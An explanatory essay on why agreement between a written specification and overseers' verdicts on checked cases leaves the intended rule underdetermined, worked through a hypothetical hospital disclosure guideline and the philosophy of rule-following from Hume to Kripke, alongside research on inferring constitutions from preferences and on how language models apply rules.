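# Why passing case-by-case checks does not settle what a written specification of human judgement says

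## Written specifications of human judgement and how cases are used to check them

A normative specification is a text meant to state how certain people would decide a class of moral or policy questions. For example, a hospital might write a confidentiality guideline to capture how its ethics committee would rule on requests for patient information. The committee members are the specification's *overseers*, the people whose judgement the text has to match and who audit it. The decision on a single request, "disclose" or "do not disclose", is a *verdict*. Every specification also needs a *reader*, the person or AI model that applies it to a case and returns a verdict.

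AI companies publish long documents of a related kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave. It is written mainly for people rather than models, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It pairs its rules with short worked examples, often on hard prompts near a decision boundary. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic has written a constitution for its general-access Claude models.

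A company that writes a specification can largely decide what goes in it. A specification of human judgement leaves its writer less freedom, because it can be wrong about the people it describes. If a committee would refuse a request but the guideline describing its judgement leads a reader to grant it, the guideline is wrong, however sensible it sounds. Overseers usually look for such errors by comparing the committee's verdicts with those of the guideline's readers on a set of cases, but it is unclear how much a lack of disagreement establishes.

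### Why a model might write the text

Writing rules by hand is slow. Experts draft a rule, test it and revise it when it fails, and they must repeat the work whenever the task's definitions change, as Thareja, Gupta and colleagues point out in *MAC* (2026). In their system, several AI agents write the rules from labelled examples. The agents were given 160 clinical documents with the private passages marked. One of the rules they produced treats a specific subtype of heart failure in a patient's history as private, but not a generic condition. The rules scored a poor 26.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, though this was more than double the 12.0 scored by the best off-the-shelf tool.

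Language models can help write specifications when there is a large volume of material to review. For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues collected around 15,000 criteria, many of them crowd-written, for how a chatbot should answer 986 contested prompts. A language model, with people reviewing its work, cut these to about four per prompt. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a reasoning model reviewed cases where members of the public disagreed with the Model Spec, proposed wording changes, and selected those that raised agreement.

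When rules can be drafted quickly, more of the work shifts to checking them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with formal rules, describes a model that drafts a rule in seconds and software that tests the draft against stored cases before a person adopts it. According to the catalogue, if no complete check exists for faults of meaning, a draft can only be the starting point for a review. This limit applies to a guideline on when to break a patient's confidence.

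### Why the overseers use cases

The committee could catch some faults by reading the guideline before approving it, but reading is a poor test of whether people would stand by the consequences. For example, most people agree that an AI should "respect autonomy". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) links this kind of agreement to Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered.

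Gaps in a specification are also hard to see from its text alone. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which someone asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet and wants the other sheets left alone. A grading list that checks whether the column exists, the sums are right and the other sheets are unchanged looks complete, but it gives the same score to an attempt with live formulas and one with pasted numbers that will never update. A third attempt restyles a header on another sheet, and the list doesn't specify whether that counts as a change. In the paper's experiments, lists that a system built using attempted solutions passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for lists that a model wrote from only the task and the starting file. The attempts may not explain the whole difference, because the first system also saw how the correct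 solution differed from the starting file.

Sometimes the overseers do not yet know their own criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but also had to grade outputs to arrive at criteria. Several added new criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. This is a reason to use cases, but it also makes the audit harder, because the judgement that the specification has to match may change during the audit.

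According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that convictions about particular cases take priority over general principles, and that people can settle a practical question together without agreeing on any principle behind it.

A *reference verdict* is the overseers' own verdict on a case. A *spot check* compares the verdicts the reader derives from the specification with the reference verdicts on a limited set of cases. The specification *passes* if enough verdicts match, and the overseers should decide in advance how many are enough.

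A mismatch between a human label and a grader's verdict does not show where the error lies. Guo and Wolfe had this problem while preparing *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), a set of 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. They wrote sample responses, had people label each one as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the verdicts of an AI grader that used a short rubric. Where the two differed, reviewers had to work out whether the rubric was wrong, the grader had misread it, or the human label was wrong.

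### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method for turning recorded choices into a text. Constitutional AI trains a model on a list of written principles, the "constitution". The inverse method starts from people's choices and derives a list of principles in five steps. The data are pairs of chatbot responses, each with a record of which one a person preferred, so a verdict here is "the first" or "the second".

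1. A language model looks at one pair and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs, with more than one prompt, to build up a large pool.
2. Software turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts similar principles into clusters.
3. To remove duplicates, the software keeps one principle from each cluster, at random.
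4. The model applies each surviving principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant". Comparing these votes with the recorded choices gives a count of right and wrong votes for each principle.
5. The software drops principles that do not help, and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top *n*.

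The 10% cut-off stops the list from filling up with trivia, but it would also remove a principle about a rare emergency, however much people cared about that principle.

The measure of success is the share of recorded choices that a model reproduces when it has the constitution in front of it. Formally, the method looks for

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad \text{subject to } |c|\le n,$$

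where $c$ is the constitution, $|c|$ the number of principles in it, $p_o$ the original choices and $p_M(c)$ the choices that model $M$ makes under $c$. If the model reproduces 43 of 65 choices, the constitution scores 66%. The reader $M$ is part of the formula, so the score belongs to the text and its reader together.

The most informative test by Findeis and colleagues used choices they had deliberately reversed, so that the worse response counted as the preferred one. Without a constitution, the model matched 27% of these reversed choices. With a constitution drawn from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the choices on pairs not used to write it. The text must have caused the improvement, since the model's own habits favoured the opposite choices. On the unreversed choices, the model agreed with people about as well without a constitution as with one, so a high score there is weak evidence about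 the text. Steps 4 and 5 mattered most, as scores fell on every dataset in the comparison without them.

Several groups have since varied the method. Movva and colleagues (2025) replaced the language-model steps with sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that break data down into recurring features. Kingslin and colleagues (2026) had simulated personas debate the principles. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues added people's written reasons for their choices and their general statements of what they wanted from AI. Bell and colleagues worried that principles about safety seldom come up in ordinary conversations and so are left out of a text based only on choices.

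In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues tested the original method on three datasets with six model set-ups. The constitutions reproduced a modest 64.5% of unseen choices on average, where guessing would give 50%, and a refined version reached 65.5%. Two ways of applying the same principles gave the same verdict only 73% of the time.

### The hospital's disclosure guideline

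Suppose a hospital gives an AI assistant access to patient records and needs a guideline on when it may disclose a patient's confidential information to an outsider. The overseers are the ethics committee. Each request has four yes/no features:

- **H**: serious harm to another person is likely.
- **L**: the law allows disclosure, whether or not the patient agrees to it.
- **C**: the patient consents.
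- **P**: the recipient is in a position to prevent the harm, should it threaten. A police officer often is; an employer usually is not.

Four yes/no features make sixteen possible combinations. In the hospital's past files, the law allowed disclosure (L) exactly when serious harm was likely (H), so the files contain only eight of the sixteen combinations.

A model studies the files and drafts this specification:

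> Disclose if the patient consents. Without consent, disclose only if serious harm to another person is likely and the recipient can prevent it.

The rule is to disclose when C or (H and P). The committee picks forty past files covering all eight combinations of C, H and P, and decides each one afresh without looking at the draft. A second model, the reader, then applies the draft to the same files. The draft passes this check only if the reader's decisions match the committee's on every file.

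| H and L | C | P | Committee's verdict | Verdict under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | disclose | disclose |
| yes | yes | no | disclose | disclose |
| yes | no | yes | disclose | disclose |
| yes | no | no | do not disclose | do not disclose |
| no | yes | yes | disclose | disclose |
| no | yes | no | disclose | disclose |
| no | no | yes | do not disclose | do not disclose |
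| no | no | no | do not disclose | do not disclose |

All forty verdicts match, and the draft passes.

### Three claims a pass might support

The hospital's managers could interpret this result in three ways. The most cautious interpretation is that the draft agrees with the committee on these forty files. This only restates what the check recorded, so it is true as long as the verdicts were written down correctly.

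A manager deciding whether to switch the assistant on will also want to know whether the draft agrees with the committee on most cases of this kind, such as most of the disclosure requests that will arrive next year. That it does is a claim about a *case population*, a stated body of cases, and whether the forty files support it depends on how they relate to that body. Published checks often leave this relation unclear. About 1,000 people took part in OpenAI's 2025 survey, and on average they agreed with a model's application of the Model Spec about 80% of the time. But OpenAI had selected the prompts, aiming for ones on which the ideal answer is open to dispute, so the figure does not carry over to everyday use. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking their absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. Hitzig and colleagues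 took more care, testing their criteria on newly written responses to 140 of the prompts, with 297 new raters and 685 returning ones. Raters preferred the response that scored higher under the criteria a little over 60% of the time.

The strongest claim is that the draft states the committee's rule and would therefore give the committee's verdict on any disclosure request, including kinds not in the files. Findeis and colleagues decline to claim this for their own method. Some of their constitutions contained a principle to prefer verbose or redundant responses, which fitted the recorded choices, but the researchers doubt that the people who made those choices were consciously following it.

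Bell and colleagues describe a choice that is easy to misinterpret. A user typed a nonsense sentence about "a flurk in my glooben", and a rater preferred the longer of two polite replies. The rater's written reasons were about tone, as the shorter reply seemed a little snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice would naturally guess that the rater valued detail.

The hospital needs more than the committee's agreement on the forty files, because the assistant will apply the text to requests that the committee has never discussed, and the hospital will treat the results as the committee's own judgement. This is so even if, as a follower of Sunstein might argue, the committee need not have a rule at all, and its members could agree on every file for different reasons without making their verdicts any worse.

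## Why agreement on checked cases leaves many rules open

The draft guideline matched the committee on all forty files, but other rules would have too. With only four yes/no features, we can count exactly how many.

### Counting the rules that fit

Call each of the sixteen combinations of the four features a case type. For this count, a rule is a list that gives one verdict for each case type, so two guidelines in different words are the same rule if they lead to the same sixteen verdicts. Each type can receive either verdict whatever the others receive, which makes

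$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

possible rules.

Each time the committee decides a file of a new type, it eliminates half the remaining rules, because half of them give the opposite verdict on that type. One type leaves 32,768 rules and two leave 16,384. A second file of the same type eliminates none, as long as the committee is consistent. The forty files cover only the eight types in which serious harm (H) and legal permission (L) coincide, so they leave $2^{16-8} = 2^8 = 256$ rules. Eight files, one of each type, would have eliminated just as many. The other thirty-two showed that the committee and the reader were consistent.

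The draft is one of the 256 rules. Each of the others is a *rival specification*, which gives the same verdicts as the draft on every case checked so far. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when several rules fit the evidence but differ on unchecked cases.

The 256 rules split evenly on every type that the committee has not decided, with 128 giving "disclose" and 128 giving "do not disclose". Someone who initially treated all 65,536 rules as equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about those types. To learn about undecided types from decided ones, an auditor has to assume in advance that some rules are more likely than others.

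The number of rules left open grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 case types. If overseers checked 1,000 of them, the other 24 would still leave $2^{24}$ rules, or about 16.8 million, consistent with every check.

### Assuming that the rule is simple

Nobody would write most of the 256 rules. One, for example, matches the draft on all the past files but, when H and L differ, requires disclosure only if the patient has not consented and the recipient can do nothing about the harm. It seems reasonable to set such rules aside and consider only simple ones.

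To keep the arithmetic short, suppose for a moment that the committee had ignored consent (C) and the recipient's position (P), and had disclosed exactly when H and L both held. Suppose also that the auditor considers only simple conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all hold. A conjunction can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it, so there are $3^4 = 81$ of them, including the one that requires nothing and always discloses. Adding the rule that never discloses makes 82. Three files are then enough to remove almost all of them:

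1. In one file all four features are present and the committee discloses. This removes the rule that never discloses and every rule that requires an absence. Sixteen remain.
2. In another, H and L are present, C and P are absent, and the committee still discloses. Rules that require C or P fail, which leaves four: always disclose, H, L, and H-and-L.
3. In a third, H and L are absent and the committee refuses. The rule that always discloses fails.

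Three rules remain: disclose if serious harm is likely, disclose if the law allows it, and disclose only if both hold. The assumption that the rule is simple excluded most of the alternatives, and that assumption did not come from the files.

The hospital's actual draft, "C or (H and P)", has the same weakness. Replacing H with L, or with "H and L", gives two more rules that reproduce every verdict in the committee's table. The three versions differ on only two of the sixteen case types. In both, the patient has not consented and the recipient is in a position to prevent harm.

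| Request | Draft: C or (H and P) | C or (L and P) | C or (H and L and P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm likely, law forbids disclosure | disclose | do not disclose | do not disclose |
| No harm likely, law allows disclosure | do not disclose | disclose | do not disclose |

For example, a police officer might ask whether a patient has threatened his brother, in a place where the law makes no exception for threats. Or the officer might have a legal power to ask for records in a fraud inquiry where nobody is in danger.

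### Why more of the same files do not help

Checking four hundred files instead of forty would not help the managers tell the three versions of the guideline apart, and neither would checking the whole archive. H and L coincide throughout the archive, so the conditions "H", "L" and "H and L" are true of exactly the same files, and the three versions give the same verdict on each one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result. Write $R_H$ for the draft and $R_L$ for the version that puts the law in place of harm. Then

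$$\frac{P(R_H \mid \text{files})}{P(R_L \mid \text{files})} = \frac{P(\text{files} \mid R_H)}{P(\text{files} \mid R_L)} \times \frac{P(R_H)}{P(R_L)}.$$

Both rules predict the recorded verdicts equally well, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. An auditor who thought the draft twice as likely as its rival before the check should still think so afterwards. This holds even if the committee sometimes makes mistakes, provided mistakes are equally likely under either rule.

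A *separating case*, on which two rival specifications give different verdicts, would help in choosing between them. The archive contains none, so the overseers would have to construct some in a later step of the audit.

### From Hume's bread to Kripke's "quus"

The count is a small instance of a problem that philosophers have discussed since the eighteenth century. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), distinguished relations of ideas from matters of fact. Thought alone can establish a relation of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty. The fact that 256 rules fit the files is also a relation of ideas in Hume's sense, but how the committee will decide next year's requests is a matter of fact.

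In the same chapter, *Section IV* of the *Enquiry*, Hume observed that people who have eaten bread expect the next loaf of similar colour and consistency to nourish them too. But he wrote that past experience gives certain information about "those precise objects only", and he asked what entitles anyone to extend that experience to other objects and later times.

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder. Even if everyone agrees that unseen cases will resemble seen ones, they still have to agree on the respect in which they are alike. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "the next emerald will be like the others" supports two conflicting predictions about its colour after that date. The hospital's files are also alike in two respects, since every disclosure without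 consent was both a response to danger and lawful.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to write number series to order. The pupil passes the teacher's tests up to 1000. Asked to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein remarks that repeating the old examples would be no use. The pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The old examples fit that order as well, so his perfect score on the tests did not show which order he was following.

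Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned the doubt on the person who does the sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the argument in detail. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

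In Kripke's example, someone who has only added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 plus 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the answer consistent with her past meaning is 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, and asks only what made her "plus" mean addition. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and thought Wittgenstein might well have disapproved of the wording.

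### What the auditor can know and what the committee has settled

Whether an auditor can know which rule the committee follows is a different question from whether anything about the committee, including its past verdicts, makes one rule the committee's own. Ginsborg, in *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020), separates the two when she sets out the sceptical reading of the pupil. The pupil's past work fits many rules, but so far this casts doubt only on the teacher's knowledge of which one he follows. She might still be sure of her own rule. The deeper problem arises when she looks back at what she meant by "+2" and finds no thought about what should follow 1000.

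Kripke's sceptic is usually read as arguing that no fact determines whether a speaker means plus or quus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If even then she can find nothing that settles that she means plus rather than quus, no such fact exists. Ginsborg, however, has defended a reading on which the challenge is about knowledge.

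The two questions have different practical consequences for the hospital. If the committee's members all know that their reason was danger to others and not the law, the auditor just doesn't know it yet and could find out by asking. But if nobody ever thought about whether harm or the law mattered, because no file required it, a member who answers today may be making a decision rather than reporting one.

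Both possibilities are compatible with ordinary views about meaning. *Philosophical Investigations* allows the teacher to insist that she already knew the pupil should write 1002. On Wittgenstein's account, this means she would have said "1002" if someone had asked her. A committee member who says "we always meant harm" might be right in the same sense. The philosopher George Wilson goes further and suggests that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". On that view, a new committee's rule could be definite for some requests and still open for others.

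The sceptic makes the much stronger claim that no fact about anyone ever settles what they mean, even on matters they have discussed for years. Kripke examines at least ten candidates for such a fact and rejects them all. Several replies to the sceptic are useful to an auditor, whether or not they succeed as philosophy.

### What the committee would have said

The best-known reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. On this view, a person likewise means addition if she would give the sum when asked, even for sums she has never met.

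Kripke's sceptic objects that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, so a function could match addition for every pair of numbers a person could manage and give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit that function as well as they fit addition. Simon Blackburn answered that even a glass has endless dispositions. For example, it is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison fails because the glass could be unchanged on Alpha Centauri, while a person who could add the enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she could be world champion.

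Mistakes are another problem for the view that a speaker's dispositions fix what she means. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on this view she has correctly computed some function other than addition. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only stable dispositions in normal situations, in which the speaker is clear-headed. Critics reply that this doesn't exclude a clear-headed speaker who means something like quus and makes mistakes in computing it. To exclude her, Warren would seem to need a clause saying that the speaker means addition, which is what he set out to explain. Kripke also objected that dispositions concern what someone *will* answer, whereas meaning bears on what she *should* answer.

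An auditor can use dispositions without solving these problems, because she does not have to explain meaning in terms of something else. The objection from enormous numbers hardly affects her. The hospital's sixteen case types would fit on one page, and the committee could rule on all of them in an afternoon. Real requests have more than four features, but they are still short enough to read.

The objection from mistakes does affect her. A committee at the end of a long meeting may be disposed to refuse everything, though no member would defend those refusals the next morning. Even if Warren's normal conditions fail as a theory of meaning, they make good practical advice, which is to decide beforehand what conditions a verdict must meet to count. Kripke's point about "should" also matters in practice, because the overseers have to say whether the specification is to match their first reactions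 or the verdicts they would stand by.

### Simpler and more natural rules

Another reply is that plus is a simpler hypothesis than quus. Kripke and Crispin Wright both reject it because people know directly what they mean by "plus", without inferring it as the best explanation of their own past answers. Also, if there is no fact about what someone means, preferring the simpler hypothesis cannot create one.

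Unlike the speaker, the auditor does infer the committee's rule from its past verdicts, and people making such inferences normally prefer simple explanations. Her difficulty is with what counts as simple. Goodman paired "grue" with "bleen", which describes things that are blue before the date and green afterwards. To someone who grew up with English, "grue" is the complicated word, since its definition mentions a date. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) invites students to define the ordinary colours in terms of the strange ones. A thing is green if it is grue before the date and bleen afterwards, so for someone who starts from "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions a date.

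The same trick works on the hospital's features. Let M mean that H and L are both present or both absent, and suppose we describe each request with M in place of L. "Disclose if the law allows it" then becomes "disclose if H and M are both present or both absent", which is no longer a simple conjunction. If the auditor repeats the count of 82 with the new features, only two rules remain, "H" and "H and M", and the second is the old "H and L". With this list of features, she would never have considered the rule about the law.

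M is an odd feature, and Goodman ruled out odd features by what he called entrenchment. People have a long record of using "green" to make predictions and no record of using "grue", so "green" is the right word to project to new cases. Entrenchment rules out M, but it does not help the auditor choose between harm and law, because hospital staff have used both ideas every day for decades. Counting conditions does not help either, because H and L are one condition each.

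David Lewis looked for a standard that would not depend on anyone's vocabulary. In 1983 he argued that some properties pick out things that are really alike, and he called these properties more natural than others. On his account, all cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of "quadding" are not. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so it is a less eligible thing to mean. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that Lewis gives the speaker no part in deciding what she means. In his 2023 version, James Shaw relies instead on everyday ideas of regularity. He holds that people mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue from the applications that are clearly good.

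Lewis and Shaw both give an auditor some reason to drop most of the 256 rules. They help her less with the last three, none of which contains an awkward "or" where they differ. Some committees defer to the law, and for one of those, a preference for natural properties would lead her to the wrong rule if harm counts as more natural than legality. A follower of Lewis could argue that it does, since laws change at borders and from year to year.

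### Shared practice

In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke concedes that no fact about Jones makes "plus" mean addition. People are still entitled to *say* that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases and are not bizarre when they differ. A customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" only needs the grocer to count as other people do.

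On Kripke's account, agreement "in enough cases" entitles Jones's neighbours to say that he means addition, but only temporarily. If he answers 5 to the next sum, they begin to lose that right. Likewise, a passed spot check of forty files gives a manager only temporary permission to stop checking. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's account to tests of language models. They point out that a speaker remains answerable to a practice in which others keep correcting her, whereas a benchmark is only an unchanging record of judgements about a fixed set of cases.

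Blackburn doubts that a community is any better off than a single speaker. Its dispositions are also finite, so a whole community could be following the function that gives 5 for the enormous numbers. Similarly, if all the committee's members agree on every file, their verdicts still fit the rule about harm as well as the rule about law, and adding members would not change that. Blackburn also notes that if whatever seems right to one person is right for her, then whatever seems right to the community is right for it. This is less of a problem for the audit, because the specification is meant to match the judgement of these particular people, though they can still be wrong about what they would decide on reflection.

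Shared training does reduce the number of rules people might plausibly be following. *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* (Child, 2024) quotes a 1939 lecture in which Wittgenstein points to a coat and says that tailors now call its colour "boo". The word might have 10,000 meanings, yet everyone in the audience would automatically use it the same way. But ethics committees often bring together people with different training. A doctor and a lawyer could agree on all forty files, automatically judge later cases by different rules, and never notice.

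Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reply to Kripke that a practice requires regular action on many occasions, but not necessarily many people. On either view, the hospital has reason to keep the committee available to correct the assistant after the draft has passed.

### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

John McDowell thinks the sceptic's first mistake is to treat whatever is in a person's mind, whether a formula or an image, as a bare sign that needs interpreting. Any interpretation is then another sign that needs interpreting, so nothing ever settles what to do. McDowell's answer comes from section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein concludes that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation". On Child's similar reading of the nearby remarks about signposts, a signpost settles which way to walk without any added interpretation.

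McDowell holds that people who can count in twos can recognise that someone else is doing so. He thinks the bizarre alternatives look equally good only to someone outside the practice, whose perspective he calls sideways-on. Ginsborg objects that this does not fit the pupil, who is still learning and so cannot be applying a rule he has already grasped. She thinks going on correctly is more basic than having a rule. On her view, writing 1004 after 1000 simply does not fit what came before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, against her, that a pattern of fitting continuations could itself be consistent with more than one meaning.

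If McDowell is right, the auditor can learn something from the committee's remarks that she could not learn from any number of verdicts. Suppose the committee says, "We told the police because somebody might have been killed." An auditor who knows how hospitals work can take those words at face value, without first ruling out quus-like meanings of "killed". (Whether an AI model that applies the guideline can do the same is a separate question about the choice of reader.) This is a reason to collect the overseers' remarks about their verdicts as well as the verdicts.

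But his view does not help her with bare verdicts. An insider can tell adding two from the pupil's strange alternative because people actually practise only the first. Disclosing to prevent harm and disclosing because the law allows it are both real practices, so someone who knows both well still could not tell from the files which one the committee had followed.

### Can the auditor ignore the strange rules?

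A practical reader may object that an audit need not consider rules that nobody holds. No hospital refuses request number 10,001 because of its number, and Kripke himself calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild".

Suppose the auditor keeps only the rules that share the draft's form, "disclose with consent; without it, disclose only if these conditions hold". Each of H, L and P can be required to be true, required to be false, or left out, so there are $3^3 = 27$ such rules, or 28 with the one that never discloses without consent. After the forty files, only the three rules in the table above remain, and a sensible committee might hold any of them. One committee might protect people in danger even at some legal risk. Another might think that elected legislators should decide when privacy gives way. A third might want both conditions, for fear that patients will otherwise stop confiding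 in their doctors.

The practical problem therefore does not depend on scepticism. Even if Kripke were completely refuted, the auditor would be no better able to tell which of the three rules the committee follows. Plausible rival rules also appear in real data. In the "glooben" example, a rule about length and a rule about tone both fitted the rater's choice.

A rival rule is far-fetched if nobody would have a reason to hold it, or if it differs from the draft only on cases that will never arise. An odd shape is a poor sign that a rule is far-fetched, since ordinary rules can change at a number or a date. The pupil's rule, with its steps at 1000 and 2000, is shaped roughly like an income tax with bands. A confidentiality policy may treat patients under sixteen differently, or follow a new statute from 1 January. An auditor who rejected every rule with an exception would reject some that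 committees hold.

The plausible rivals deserve more attention, partly because a small change in circumstances can make them give different verdicts. Suppose a new law lets hospitals give patients' records to the police in fraud inquiries. Requests will then arrive in which the law allows disclosure but nobody is in danger. Under the draft, the assistant refuses these requests, while under the rival rule about the law, it hands over the records. The committee's verdicts gave the drafting model no reason to write "serious harm" rather than "the law allows it". The wording came from the model's own expectations about how hospitals decide, and the forty files could not have shown whether the committee shares them.

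## Decide who or what will apply the text

A written rule may seem to avoid the problem with the forty files. A list of verdicts covers only the files it was made from, whereas the draft guideline also covers requests that nobody has seen. For instance, it appears to clearly require a refusal in the fraud inquiry, even though the committee might decide otherwise.

That example is clear, but other requests are harder. Suppose a patient tells a nurse that he is going to burn down his brother's workshop while it is empty, and the police ask the nurse about it. One reader counts the loss of a livelihood as serious harm and discloses the threat, while another thinks only injury counts and refuses. Both can defend their verdicts from the same words in the draft.

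### Why more definitions do not remove the reader

Section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* opens with the problem that a rule seems unable to settle what anyone should do, because any action will fit it under some interpretation. Writing the right interpretation into the text adds more words that need interpreting. If the committee defined serious harm as death or grave injury, a reader would still have to decide whether that includes a breakdown, or a fire that might spread to the flat next door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a speaker claims to have learned a general instruction for adding, Kripke's sceptic similarly replies that the instruction is as open to deviant interpretation as the word "plus".

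Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply this argument to machines. They hold that better drafting cannot solve the problem, because no rule contains the criteria for its own application. One of their examples is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V shape and charged down the field. No rule prohibited the wedge, and the game's rule-makers had to outlaw it. The old rules left out something that people cared about, but they were not ambiguous, since every reader would have agreed that the wedge was legal. An auditor who compares several readers' interpretations can therefore find an ambiguous word, but not an omission that all the readers accept.

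Later in section 201, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding rather than concluding that rules are useless, and McDowell's reply to the sceptic starts from there. Hospital staff can agree on nearly every request without a definition of "the patient consents" because they learned the phrase by using it among colleagues who corrected them. This shared practice settles most readings without extra text.

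Even so, the text produces no verdicts until someone applies it. Write $r(T,x)$ for the verdict that reader $r$ gives on case $x$ under text $T$, and $c(x)$ for the committee's own verdict. The *disagreement rate* is the share of a case population on which the two differ:

$$d(T,r) = \Pr_x\big[\,r(T,x) \neq c(x)\,\big].$$

The formula gives no rate for $T$ alone. In the hospital's check, a second model applied the draft to the forty files. If a different model will answer the real requests, the managers can learn little from the forty matches about how that model will apply the draft.

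### Whether a model reads rules as people do

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that language models take part in the practices that give words their meaning. On this view, a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means acting where other people can evaluate and correct what one does. In practice, a nurse who misreads the guideline will probably hear about it from a colleague and do better next week, but a model will usually repeat the mistake until someone changes the text, the instructions or the model.

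The auditor only needs to know whether the model's verdicts match those of people who follow rules, not whether the model truly follows rules itself. Researchers can test whether the verdicts match.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports more encouraging results from cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. Suppose a household bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while one with filthy bare feet does the reverse. The researchers asked 115 people and four models to rate whether characters in short stories had broken such rules. Some stories were new, so the models could not have memorised people's answers. Both wording and purpose affected the ratings given by people and by every model. People gave slightly less weight to wording in the new stories,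 which the researchers had not expected, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

In a second experiment, with four newer and smaller models, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91, and never below 0.775. It stayed high when the researchers reworded the instructions and reversed the rating scale. But a correlation only measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A reader that was always a little stricter than the committee could have a correlation of 1.0 with it and still refuse many requests the committee would grant.

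Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, got much worse results from older models, most of which had little training beyond predicting text. They gave 15 models 138 disputes over insurance contracts and worded each question nine ways, such as "is John covered?" and "is John not covered?". Models gave consistent verdicts under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Some wordings contained double negatives, which people find hard too, but leaving out the four most disruptive wordings raised the consistent share to just 33%. GPT-4 did best, but even after the researchers adjusted its cut-off using the human answers, it predicted the majority's verdict only 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured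 cover for damage from an "internal source", but only 17% of people did.

Current models are far more capable, and the results of Nunes and colleagues are a better guide to them. But the sensitivity to wording is still a reason to treat the question the model is asked as part of the reader. Otherwise a manager who wants a particular verdict can keep rephrasing the request until the assistant gives it.

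Models also vary less than people do. On a seven-point scale, people's ratings of the same story had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with just under 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, even though Nunes and colleagues had tuned the models' randomness to match people's. This is a problem if the committee is divided. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Critics mostly ask whether a model can reliably give the correct answer, but asking for the ordinary meaning also presupposes that there is only one. If half the committee would count the burnt workshop as serious harm and half would not, a single model may return "do not disclose" every time, and nobody will notice that the guideline left the matter open.

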